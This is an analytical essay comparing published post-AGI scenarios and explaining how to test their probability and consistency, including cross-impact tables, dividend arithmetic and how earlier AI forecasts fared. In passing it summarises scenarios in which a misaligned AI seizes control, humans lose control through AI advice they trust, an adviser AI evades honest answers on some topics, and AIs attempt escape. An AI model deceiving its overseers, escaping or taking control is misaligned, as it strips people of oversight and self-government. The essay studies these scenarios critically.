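Comparing post-AGI worlds can show what most authors imagine and what hardly any do. The table covers eight worlds from earlier sections: a first-prize and a second-prize winner from the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest, the two endings of *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, the Foresight Institute's two AI Pathways, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*.

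Another reader might fill in some cells differently. The answers for every world except the two from *AI 2027* are based largely on published summaries, interviews and reviews. A dash means these sources don't cover the question.

| World | Who controls AI | Income | States | What people do all day | Standing of AIs | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 281 (first prize) | — | — | — | Reflect in hive minds, go on screen-free retreats | — | — |
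| Core Central (second prize) | Core Central and its regional Cores | — | The world moves "beyond" nation states | Deal with AI teachers, doctors and therapists | Some work for a UN agency; rights — | A UN agency speaks for many cultures; wealth — |
| Race ending | A misaligned AI | Basic income, until 2030 | US and China, both captured by AI | Token jobs, entertainment | They rule; legal status — | Poverty ends, then nearly everyone dies |
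| Slowdown ending | A committee of 10 to 20 people | Basic income, makeshift state jobs, AI shares | World government under US control | Consume, turn to religion or reject consumerism | Government decides; what it decides — | Basic income and aid end poverty |
| AI 2040 | Competing companies under US–Chinese rules | Citizen's dividend | US and China lead, others mostly observe | Few Americans work; people consult AI assistants | AIs work out the hard cases | $1,200 a year per adult |
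| Tool AI | People, using AI with limited independence | Work, and dividends from public funds | Existing states | — | — | — |
| d/acc | Many local groups | Work, and ventures such as microgrids | — | Scientists split their careers; others — | — | Poorer regions risk blackouts |
| Age of Em | Clans of copied minds | Low wages for ems, investments for humans | Dense cities; states — | Ems work, humans live on capital | Ems earn, borrow and marry | People who own nothing may starve; countries — |

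### What recurs

Four of the eight worlds have a basic income or a public dividend, funded in different ways. In the slowdown ending, the government taxes the AI companies or perhaps nationalises them. In the Tool AI pathway, public funds own shares. In *AI 2040*, according to the trading platform Webull, the American government charges for permits to use computing power and robots and pays out most of the fees. The permits are valuable because governments limit how many exist, so this dividend depends on those limits in a way that one from a share fund wouldn't. If the deal with China collapsed and the limits ended, the dividend could shrink just when people had no wages to fall back on.

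AI advisers also appear in four worlds, and in three of them they explain why politics suddenly works. In both endings of *AI 2027*, politicians who take advice from AI treat people who have lost their jobs with "uncharacteristic generosity". Astral Codex Ten admits that readers may wonder where the political will in *AI 2040* comes from. In that scenario, voters, politicians and the media learn to trust AI forecasters. Such advisers are convenient for storytelling because a sufficiently wise one can remove almost any political obstacle. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, humans also lose control through AI advice they trust, and in the slowdown ending the adviser on everyone's phone tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

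Better health and expansion into space each appear in four worlds. A settlement between the United States and China appears in three, and none of these settlements depends on trust. In the slowdown ending, both countries switch to chips that can run only a jointly designed AI. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips run the new AI, a country that wanted to attack would first have to fight and defeat its own machines. *AI 2040* relies on inspectors instead. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

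The most common feature, found in at least six of the eight worlds, is that people still own assets and profit from them, though few of the scenarios examine this assumption. Early investors become trillionaires in the race ending, d/acc communities sell electricity, and Hanson's humans live on their investments. *On Owning Galaxies*, which doubts that ownership would survive superintelligence, names Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner among the "serious people" who expect it to.

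### Is the agreement evidence?

These counts exaggerate the agreement, because three of the eight worlds come from the AI Futures Project. The eight worlds come from only five groups of authors: the first-prize winner, the Cambridge team behind Core Central, the AI Futures Project, the Foresight Institute and Hanson. The dividend, advisers, better health and space each appear in the work of two of these groups, and the settlement with China appears in the work of only one.

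Even the five groups aren't independent. The Foresight Institute lists Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the contest, as contributors to its pathways. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argued with the contest's organisers when they announced it. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both AI Futures Project scenarios, had reviewed Hanson's book years earlier. Some phrases recur too. *AI 2027* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Alexander uses nearly the same words for the paused AIs of *AI 2040*. Policy institutes are also connected to these groups. For example, the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including the AI Futures Project, while writing its own five futures.

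The shared features may still be right, but a reader should judge each one by the reasons for it, not by how many worlds contain it. The reason for expecting income without wages is strong. If AI does nearly all the work and people still survive, their income has to come from property, the state or charity. Hanson also concluded that it would come from property, but he did so by applying standard economics to a different technology. That supports the conclusion better than another scenario by the same team would.

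The public dividend recurs less consistently. Hanson, who mostly set aside whether his world was a good one, includes no dividend for people without property. The worlds with a dividend are either hopeful or, like the race ending, run by an AI trying to keep people calm. The dividend seems to come from somebody's wish to keep people content rather than from the technology.

### Whose lives are thin or absent?

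The column on the standing of AIs has the most gaps. In a footnote, *AI 2027* says it doesn't matter for the story whether its AIs are sentient. Another footnote lists the rights and welfare of "digital minds" among the questions a government would have to settle, but doesn't say how the government settles that one. In *AI 2040*, people plan to trade with any AI that tries to escape instead of treating it purely as an enemy. This gives AIs some standing, but as a safety measure. Only Hanson describes what his digital workers earn, whom they marry and how they retire, which he can do because they are copies of humans.

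The size of this gap depends on whether AIs have experiences. Kokotajlo said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a billion AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed might solve alignment in a few years. If those AIs have experiences, they would live through 100 billion years of subjective time each calendar year, about twelve times as much as all humans together. A description of only the humans would then leave out most of what anyone in that world felt. Authors can't be expected to know whether AIs have experiences, but they could state their assumption.

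Countries outside the great powers get a little more attention. In the slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily in early 2028 as they become irrelevant. A year later, foreign aid has helped end their poverty, but the story leaves out who decided to send it and why. In *AI 2040*, other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since these countries can't do much with AI.

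That share is modest. Webull reports that the American government pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults outside the United States and China. The total of $4.8 trillion a year is far more than all of today's foreign aid, but each person gets only about $3.30 a day, though cheap goods made by robots might make it go further. Webull gives the American dividend as $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Astral Codex Ten's figures are different, perhaps because they adjust for falling prices. If the foreign payment dates from 2032, an American receives about 38 times as much as a Nigerian. An author can give these countries decisions and consequences of their own, as L Rudolf L does in *A History of the Future*, where some poor countries ban AI and one lets its people starve.

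Control by an elected legislature is also nearly absent. In the slowdown ending, a presidential candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and this satisfies most of the public. *AI 2040* comes closer, because each government regulates its own companies and humans keep making policy.

Other suspected blind spots are harder to establish. Religion and crime both appear: Hanson's ems worship, and the slowdown ending has people turning to religion and a surveillance system that fights crime. Children and animals receive little attention in *AI 2027*. The slowdown ending has half a sentence on whether parents may use AI to make sure their children never lose their faith, and the race ending stores scans of animals in a memory bank. But each contest winner came with two stories about daily life, so families may not be absent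 from the whole set. The transition period is also covered. *AI 2027* covers it only briefly, but *AI 2040* describes it year by year, and the AI Pathways are almost entirely about it.

### Two chief executives and their futures

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for pictures of the future that many people share and that institutions publicly promote. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing how nations such as the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary implies how people ought to live and who should be in charge.

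Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this idea to two essays from the autumn of 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, Sam Altman of OpenAI promises that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, Amodei foresees cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan, and growth that could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within a decade. Barkett read each essay closely, then compared them, looking for what they shared despite their different styles.

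He found four rhetorical moves in both. Each author rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. Each presents AI as the next stage of history, as when Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age". Each mentions risks but keeps the same conclusion. Altman, for example, concedes that jobs will change but says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Each also makes his company seem necessary without discussing its competitors, revenue or investors.

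Barkett concludes that such essays narrow the futures people can imagine. If AGI is presented as where history was already going, a slower pace or development led by another institution looks outdated before anyone has argued against it. Both essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries but give them no part in deciding what to build. Because the two men are rivals with reasons to sound different, yet produced the same structure, Barkett attributes it partly to the position their companies occupy.

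This last step is the weakest. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two essays are no more independent than the scenarios in the table. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity, but thinks they can't explain all of it. The category of the risk that changes nothing is also so loose that it includes both Altman's single sentence of concession and Amodei's analysis of five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. Yet those factors do change Amodei's forecast, since they are part of why his main estimate is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade or less, and not the thousand years he also considers.

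Length may explain some omissions, since Altman could hardly have compared systems of government in a thousand words. It is a less convincing explanation for Amodei, who discussed a novel by Iain M. Banks but not Anthropic's investors. Amodei said he avoided uploaded minds and space exploration because they make readers take the subject less seriously. The AI Futures Project moved its material on galaxies to an epilogue for much the same reason. A theme can therefore be missing from a published future because its author worried about how readers would react, even if the author thinks about it often.

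The reply works better against the claim about readers' imaginations. Leaving out an alternative doesn't stop anyone else from describing it, and since 2024 other authors have published scenarios depicting a ten-year delay, a world of tools and a network of local microgrids. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers responded, and calls the essays attempts to fix a picture of the future. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* raises a similar worry from inside the field, that politicians repeating "a permanent underclass is fine as long as everyone is rich by 2026 standards" will drop the second half. This is also a guess about readers, but researchers could test it by asking people to summarise the epilogue and seeing what they leave out.

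Barkett's main remedy is to create public forums where people treat each turning point in AI development as a choice. A scenario can do some of this, as *AI 2027* does by making the future depend on a 6–4 committee vote that two members could have changed. Neither chief executive's essay presents the future this way.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a wider range of views, using one text for each. *The Problem*, by MIRI, represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents those who want to speed AI up. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text promotes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology,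 and how much choice people still have.

MIRI argues that everyone, including the builder, would lose if a superintelligence were misaligned, so governments must be able to stop its development. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem, and sees regulation as the main threat. DAIR wants communities that technology has harmed to help design it, and considers it legitimate to refuse a harmful system even if the system would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three views treat the course of AI as largely fixed, and so present governments as having fewer options than they do.

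That fits Andreessen's manifesto better than the other two. Calling for an off switch makes sense only if people can still use it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev report that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. They describe their study as a snapshot, and one manifesto can't represent a whole movement, particularly since manifestos are meant to state a position forcefully.

Of the eight worlds in the table, the race ending is close to what MIRI fears, and several others include Andreessen's abundance. None matches DAIR's future, in which the people most affected by a system can refuse it. The d/acc pathway comes closest because it has local institutions, but its communities choose which technology to adopt and seldom whether to adopt any. This gap exists partly because critics who regard AGI as a distraction from present harms have little reason to write about the world after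 it arrives. A collection of post-AGI worlds will therefore mostly contain the hopes and fears of people who expect AGI.

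## How can a scenario's plausibility and consistency be tested?

When scenario writers know each other, their agreement is weak evidence, so a reader has to test each scenario separately. A reader can start by estimating the scenario's probability, which takes only multiplication.

### How probable is the whole story?

A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. If a scenario has twelve steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹², or about 7%.

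To find a scenario's probability, each event's probability must be estimated given the events before it. When each event helps to cause the next, the scenario is more probable than the product of the events' separate probabilities. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of taking over most office work by 2033. If it does, the chance of a public dividend by 2040 is 50%, and if it doesn't, 10%. The overall chance of a dividend is then 34%. Multiplying 60% by 34% gives about a 20% chance of both events, but the correct figure is 60% times 50%, or 30%, because the loss of office jobs makes a dividend more likely.

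Readers often mistakenly judge a story more likely because it has more detail. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The pair of events can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since any future that contains both contains a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the pair. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called the error the conjunction fallacy.

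The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and a detailed AI scenario gives its readers hundreds of such reasons. The AI Futures Project warns that people who have written a future in painstaking detail may also overestimate its likelihood, simply because they can imagine it more easily than futures they haven't written.

Critics can also misuse the multiplication. They can split twelve steps into twenty-four, give each one 80%, and lower the total to 0.5% without changing the story. A low figure for one story also doesn't refute the class of outcomes it represents, because almost every scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, including those that turn out to be roughly right. If six of the twelve steps are incidental, like the type of weapon in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and the outcome is the same however they turn out, then the outcome has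 a probability of at least 0.8⁶, or 26%, and any other route to it adds more.

### Plausible but improbable

Many scenario writers would object to multiplying probabilities in this way, because they claim only that their futures are plausible, meaning that they could happen given what is known. Any number of conflicting futures can be plausible, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. In a 2014 article on scenario planning, Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin treat plausibility and probability as different standards, and argue that a scenario can also be useful because it makes people uncomfortable. This is worth considering when testing plausibility, because people often find a future plausible just because it feels familiar.

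In 2013, Arnim Wiek and colleagues proposed judging a scenario's plausibility by whether there is enough evidence to think it could occur. The evidence might be that its parts have happened before, are happening somewhere now, or are at least possible in theory.

*AI 2040* includes a public dividend and an economy that nearly doubles every year. The dividend has a clear precedent, since Alaska has paid its residents one from an oil fund since 1982. No large economy has ever doubled in a year, so the growth needs support from theory. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the industries it needs to copy itself. It estimates that the economy could double in about a year, even with no technological improvement beyond automation and after allowing for construction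 delays and depleted resources.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. At 4.5%, an economy doubles in about sixteen years. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but doubt that it will raise GDP that quickly, and they make no claim about 2080.

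These two results are compatible because one concerns what an economy could do after full automation and the other concerns how soon AI will change the existing economy. But *AI 2040* depends on the growth coming early. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that the scenario has 50% growth in 2032, and that critics dispute its assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and how much automated research achieves. The growth is therefore plausible by Wiek's standard, but there is good reason to doubt that it would happen by 2032.

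### Can all the parts be true together?

A scenario can consist of plausible parts that don't fit together. The Centre for Future Generations looked for such conflicts among the 512 combinations of answers to its nine questions. Its team checked pairs and triplets of answers rather than reading every combination. Rejecting a pair or triplet eliminated every combination that contained it. The centre describes four of these rejections, which by themselves would leave 210 combinations.

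Only one of the four rejections is supposed to be of a contradiction in terms. It rules out combining a clear front-runner (one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors), an American lead over China of less than a year, and no multilateral agreement. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The centre's explanation also mistakenly defines the narrow lead as at least a year, which would remove the conflict altogether. This rejection eliminates 64 combinations, so the definitions are worth checking.

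The centre also rejected an arms race without automated AI research, which eliminated 128 combinations. It argued that governments were unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. This judgement about governments might be wrong, since they could start a race because they expect such gains. The other two rejections were for relevance. When a team says it removed "inconsistent" futures, it helps to ask which were impossible and which the team just found unlikely or unhelpful.

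Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, makes these judgements explicit. The analyst lists the main features of a world and the states each could take, then scores how each state affects every state of the other features, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports). A combination of one state per feature is consistent if no feature has another state with a higher total score, given the states chosen for the other features.

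This small example uses invented scores for three features: whether one company or many control advanced AI, whether paid work is rare or common, and whether the government pays a large dividend. The table gives scores for only one state of each feature, and the opposite state gets the opposite score.

| If this is the case | Effect on "many companies" | Effect on "work is rare" | Effect on "dividend" |
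|---|---|---|---|
| Many companies | | +2 | +1 |
| One company | | +1 | −3 |
| Work is rare | −1 | | +2 |
| Work is common | +1 | | −2 |
| Dividend | +2 | +1 | |
| No dividend | −2 | −2 | |

Each score needs a reason. A single company gets −3 for the dividend because it would be powerful enough to block the tax that pays for it. Rare work gets +2 because voters without wages would demand a dividend. Having no dividend gets −2 for rare work because people with no other income would take almost any job.

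A world with many companies, rare work and a dividend is consistent if each feature has a higher total than its opposite. A feature's total is the sum of the scores it receives from the other two. "Many companies" gets −1 from rare work and +2 from the dividend, for a total of +1, while its opposite, "one company", gets −1. "Work is rare" gets 2 + 1 = 3 and "dividend" gets 1 + 2 = 3, so they also score higher than their opposites, and the world is consistent. In the table below, a positive total favours the state in the column heading and a negative total favours its opposite.

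| Companies | Work | Dividend | Many companies | Work is rare | Dividend | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Rare | Yes | +1 | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Many | Rare | No | −3 | 0 | +3 | No |
| Many | Common | Yes | +3 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Many | Common | No | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| One | Rare | Yes | +1 | +2 | −1 | No |
| One | Rare | No | −3 | −1 | −1 | No |
| One | Common | Yes | +3 | +2 | −5 | No |
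| One | Common | No | −1 | −1 | −5 | Yes |

Two of the eight worlds pass the test. The world with one company, little work and a dividend fails. It is close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where a small committee controls the AI and most people live on a basic income. Under these scores, whoever controls the AI would stop paying. The story could still hold, but it needs a reason for people with so much power to keep paying people who have none. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway, which has both jobs and dividends, resembles another world that fails. It would need something more, such as a limit on how independent AI may be, to stop competing companies from automating the jobs.

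Changing a single score can also change the result. Matthew Barnett argued that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive, in which case people without a dividend couldn't live on any job they found. An analyst who accepts this disputed claim might change the effect of "no dividend" on rare work from −2 to 0. The world with one company, no dividend and common work would then fail the test, and a much worse one with one company, no dividend and rare work would pass instead. An analyst should therefore always try changing the scores that are most in doubt.

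The method becomes laborious as the number of features grows. Three features with two states each need 12 scores, but the Centre for Future Generations' nine would need 144. The method also considers effects only in pairs, and it leaves out time, so it can't show whether a consistent world is reachable from the present. Consistent worlds aren't necessarily probable either. The method is good at catching combinations that an author chose because they make a good story.

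### Does the dividend in *AI 2040* add up?

When a scenario gives figures, a reader can check whether they are consistent with each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. But Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the story cap growth at one doubling a year, so the economy can grow at most fourfold in that time. The dividend therefore grows at least 16-fold relative to the economy that funds it.

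One possible explanation is that the state pays out a rising share of the economy's output. For this alone to close the gap, the share would have to be 16 times as large in 2035 as in 2033. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it would have to start at 6.25% or less. If $25,000 is 6.25% of output per adult, that output is $400,000 in 2033, compared with roughly $115,000 in the United States in 2025. By 2035 the dividend would absorb everything the country produced, leaving nothing for new factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that even with moderate saving, its automated economy takes around two years to double instead of one. A country that pays out nearly everything for people to spend would struggle to grow nearly as fast as the cap allows, unless technology also improved very quickly.

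Falling prices are another possible explanation. Astral Codex Ten states that its dollar amounts already adjust for "extreme" deflation. Growth figures normally adjust for prices too, so deflation should cancel out unless the two adjustments use different prices, which they might. If AI makes consumer goods cheaper much faster than it makes power stations cheaper, a dividend measured in consumer goods will grow faster than GDP. But to explain a factor of 16, consumer prices would have to fall by 75% a year relative to prices in general for two years. The scenario gives little sign of such a split, because the AI Futures Project has world output and the average person's real wealth both growing about 200-fold during the 2030s.

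In Astral Codex Ten's own explanation, the government ties the dividend to computing power because the prices of most other things are falling so fast. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* warns that if cheap AI causes broad price declines, GDP in current dollars and federal revenue could both shrink even while real output holds steady. The government would then find it harder to pay a dividend fixed in dollars, which is a practical reason to tie it to computing power instead.

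For this link to explain the whole rise, computing power would have to grow eightfold each year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that raw computing capacity in the United States more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 (growth of over 200%). After adjusting for better and cheaper models, they find that AI output grew more than 21-fold a year (over 2,000%). Two years at the lower rate would turn $25,000 into $225,000, and at the higher rate into about $11 million. The reported $1.6 million lies between them, so a dividend tied to computing power could outgrow the economy by this much.

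However, it would not make people 64 times richer. If everyone's claim on computing power grows 64-fold while the output of everything grows fourfold, they can't all exchange those claims for 64 times as many houses and meals. The link to computing power is the best of the three explanations for the reported figures, but it means the $1.6 million is closer to a quantity of computing power valued in dollars than to an income in today's sense. A rising share probably also explains part of the increase.

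Other figures from the same scenario are easier to accept. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The dividend grows 22-fold by 2035, while the cap allows eightfold growth. An increase in the dividend from 20% of output to 56% would explain the remaining factor of 2.8. That seems possible in this scenario, where AI's share of labour reaches 85% by 2035. After 2035 the dividend grows tenfold in five years, well within the cap.

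Deflation alone can't reconcile the two sets of figures. It could explain why Astral Codex Ten's amount for 2035 is higher than Benzinga's, but not why its starting amount is lower and comes a year later. Readers could settle the question with the dividend's share of output in each year and the prices used in the adjustment. Astral Codex Ten refers readers to the scenario's economics supplement for the adjustment.

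The payments to other countries pass the check. Benzinga reports that they rise from $1,200 a year for each adult to $10,000 by 2035. If the first figure is for 2032, that is about three doublings in three years, roughly the most the cap allows. But the American dividend grows much faster over the same period. It would go from 38 times the foreign payment to 100 times, and a hopeful scenario should include an explanation for that.

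### Would the plan survive being tried?

Arithmetic can't show whether China would sign the deal that the dividend depends on. For questions like this, the AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", its method for testing whether a policy can succeed in a believable timeline. The method tests one plan, unlike scenario planning, which usually explores many futures.

Retraining is an example of a policy that sounds promising but fails, because AGI can also do the jobs that people are retraining for. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines eventually found new ones, so the government might plan to retrain people again. In the timeline, AGI takes over all office work, and the office workers move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to decide how many such jobs there are, and how long automated researchers need to build robots that can do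 the manual ones.

The slogan "Beat China to AGI" has a different flaw, because it leaves out what happens after the race is won. The essay quotes Gwern Branwen, who asks what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence or enjoy the growth until China caught up. An author who turns the slogan into a timeline has to choose among these options. A call for "democratic, multinational" development may not yield a timeline even as far as AGI if its author can't describe who would build what.

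The essay's most debatable example is legal liability for AI companies. A liability law would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision in *AI 2027* about whether to keep using Agent-4, but the essay accepts that liability might help in other futures. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy find a scenario in which the policy changes the outcome, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort their main expectations to reach it. The Tool AI pathway could be such a scenario, because it would give liability years to take effect. The debate would then be about which timeline is more realistic, which is a clearer question than whether liability helps in general.

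While writing, the author is supposed to check whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A commenter on the essay objected that Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seem to follow his moods more than anyone's interests. One of the essay's authors replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally if there is a stated reason to expect this, but that relying on it still counts against the plan. Another commenter pointed out that every scenario rests on assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who obeys without being forced. This objection is more serious because checking incentives won't reveal such problems, for example that a president might want to pause AI but have no legal power to do so.

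The essay lists four drawbacks of scenarios. Readers argue about details that don't matter, a scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, authors can feel they understand parts they skipped over, and everyone may become too attached to one future. It calls the last of these perhaps the biggest risk and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points. *AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four alternative plans, but these mainly vary what the United States does. Testing whether Plan A is robust would require keeping the plan and changing the world around it, for example by making alignment much harder or letting China build its own supply of chips.

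The greatest weakness may be that the person who proposes the policy also writes everyone else's reactions to it. The essay doesn't list this weakness, but the AI Futures Project nearly identifies it when explaining why scenario scrutiny is so rare. Advocates don't want to expose problems in their own plans, and testing a rival's plan is a lot of work for little reward. One remedy is a tabletop exercise, in which other people play the opponents. Another, which takes less effort, is to let a critic write the opponents' moves and require the author to answer each of them.

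### A checklist for readers

1. Which steps does the outcome really depend on, and what do you get if you multiply their probabilities, each given the earlier ones?
2. Has each important part happened before, or does it exist somewhere now? If it is only possible in theory, why would it happen by the date given?
3. Do any two features undermine each other, and what does the author offer to hold them together?
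4. Which single judgement, if you changed it, would make a different world consistent?
5. Do the amounts, growth rates and dates agree once they are in the same units?
6. At each turning point, what would each government or company rather do, and who has the authority to stop it?
7. Would the plan still work if its most convenient assumption were false?

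## Have these exercises proved accurate or useful?

It takes years to learn whether a scenario was accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the longest records to check. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year up to 2026.

### How did the 2021 essay do?

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo. He had foreseen training runs that cost over $100 million, American limits on chip sales to China, and "bureaucracies" of AI models that call on one another and review each other's work, which developers now call agent frameworks. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says he got everything right but then lists exceptions, such as the chip limits, which he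 had predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022.

A forum user who graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 judged 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or near misses, and 7 wrong. The grader marked seven of the nine predictions for 2022 correct, but only seven of the sixteen for 2024. These figures are rough because the grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

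The grader also had the impression that technical predictions did better than predictions about society, and Kokotajlo's interview with Collier supports this. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet until American liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He said that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left when they moderated content, and he had assumed they would continue with better tools. Some of them later backed Donald Trump. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did, and predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when there are billions. The weaker predictions about society matter because depictions of post-AGI worlds consist mostly of claims about society.

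Selection is also a problem, because people remember the essay for having done well. If twenty people had written such essays and each had a 10% chance of looking prescient by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, since it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

The authors assess their scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, something that takes three months there would take four in reality. They have published several of these estimates, and their own expectations have also changed.

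| Date | Progress compared with the story | What the authors expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | "Somewhat slower" | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Full coding automation in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace | Slightly earlier dates than before |
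| November 2026 | AI's speed-up of AI progress five months ahead | An AI that can replace all human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

The February figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against a prediction of 85%. The leading American company was up to two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the story. The paper averages its results by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure of 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favourable, finding progress only about a month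 behind.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most because the whole plot depends on it. The score understates the prediction's accuracy because the authors later lowered their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they thought AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and expected 20% by the end of the year. If the true figures were 3% and 11%, the speed-up grew by eight points, close to the ten they predicted. But measured from the original 10%, it grew by only one point, which gives a score of 10%.

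By August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported better results overall but also some wrong political predictions. In the story, China's government had by then merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority. The authors had not heard of any such moves and thought they would have if these had happened. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspected they had picked the wrong survey to measure it.

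The authors changed their dates less than some headlines implied. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the new forecast of the early 2030s with 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, not their median. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030, although the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028.

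The November reversal was larger. It followed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to the company for this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone now multiplies the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

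This evidence is important but hard to check. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration. If AI's 80% share of the acceleration is treated as an exponent of 0.8, which reproduces the authors' 1.7, the low end of that range gives AI a multiplier of only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. AI's effect on AI research was the scenario's worst score in February but the reason for judging reality ahead of the scenario in November, so neither assessment should count for much alone.

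### Most forecasters expected less

Comparing scenarios with other forecasts is useful because a scenario can get many details wrong and still be better than the alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that what they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months.

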